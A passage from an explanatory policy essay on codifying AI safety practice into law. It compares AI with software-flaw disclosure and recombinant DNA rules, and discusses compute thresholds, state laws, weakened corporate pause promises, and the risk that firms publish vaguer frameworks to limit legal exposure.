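**6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.**

That is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one, although the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. R1, the release that pushed OpenAI towards open weights, would therefore have fallen outside all three state laws unless its additional training had been enormous.

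The US government used export controls to shut off a model in June 2026. California's law had been in force for five months by then, but it gave the state no power to shut one off.

### What each field codified

| | Software flaws | Recombinant DNA | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules took from practice | Private reporting and a process for fixing flaws | Precautions that increase with risk | Publishing a safety framework and following it |
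| Age of the practice | About 13 years between the first RFPolicy and the first ISO standard | Less than two years between the call for a pause and the NIH guidelines | About two years between Anthropic's first scaling policy and SB 53 |
| Had it already broken? | Individuals had often broken it, but it survived | No known breach | Companies still published frameworks, but had weakened their promises to pause |
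| Source of pressure | Governments, as buyers and regulators | The main research funder | State attorneys general and the European Commission |
| Main gap | Researchers and attackers elsewhere | Private companies and secret weapons programmes | Developers below the thresholds |

Biologists had the easiest task because they wrote rules while everyone was still holding back. Lawmakers took up AI after companies had begun to qualify their promises. By the time Illinois passed its law in July 2026, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The states wrote into law the part of the practice that companies were still willing to follow, which made the laws easier to pass and less likely to delay a model's release.

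### The risks of codifying early

Early rules may rest on a poor understanding of the danger. In the years after 1976, biologists came to think that most recombinant DNA experiments were much safer than they had feared. Congress had considered several bills on the subject but passed none, so NIH could loosen its guidelines starting in 1978 without waiting for a new law.

A less flexible rule could conflict with newer practice, as may happen in software security. China's 2021 ban on publishing flaws before a patch exists is based on the assumption that secrecy still protects users. A researcher there may break the ban by following the Linux kernel's new rule, which treats flaws found with AI as public from the start.

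A threshold based on computing power can also go out of date. Suppose developers learn to reach the same ability with a third as much computing each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Unless lawmakers lowered the threshold, developers the law did not cover would soon be able to offer a dangerous ability that it had covered at first.

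Lowering the threshold would also increase the risk that rules favour incumbents. Audits, lawyers and reports cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one, which is why the states start their main duties at $500 million in revenue. But entrants have the least to lose by releasing, so the exemption that protects competition also leaves out the companies most likely to abandon restraint. A rule could partly solve this by basing the threshold on a model's tested abilities instead of its developer's revenue, with the government paying for small developers' tests, though the tests would have to be updated as models improve.

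Finally, people may stop doing more than a rule demands. In an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six introduce a small fine for parents who picked up their children late. Late pickups at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt bad about making the staff wait seem to have treated the fine as the price of an extra service.

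AI laws could have a similar effect, and they add a financial reason to promise less. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to break than a strict one. The Illinois law only encourages companies to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Companies can protect themselves by keeping a modest document for regulators and a more ambitious one for everyone else. OpenAI already keeps its document for legal requirements separate from its Preparedness Framework.

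So far, the leading companies have done more than the law requires. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, though California's law did not require it to. But its lead over competitors was short and its revenue was growing quickly that year. A company under more financial pressure might be more likely to point out that it had published its framework, followed it and done everything the law required.
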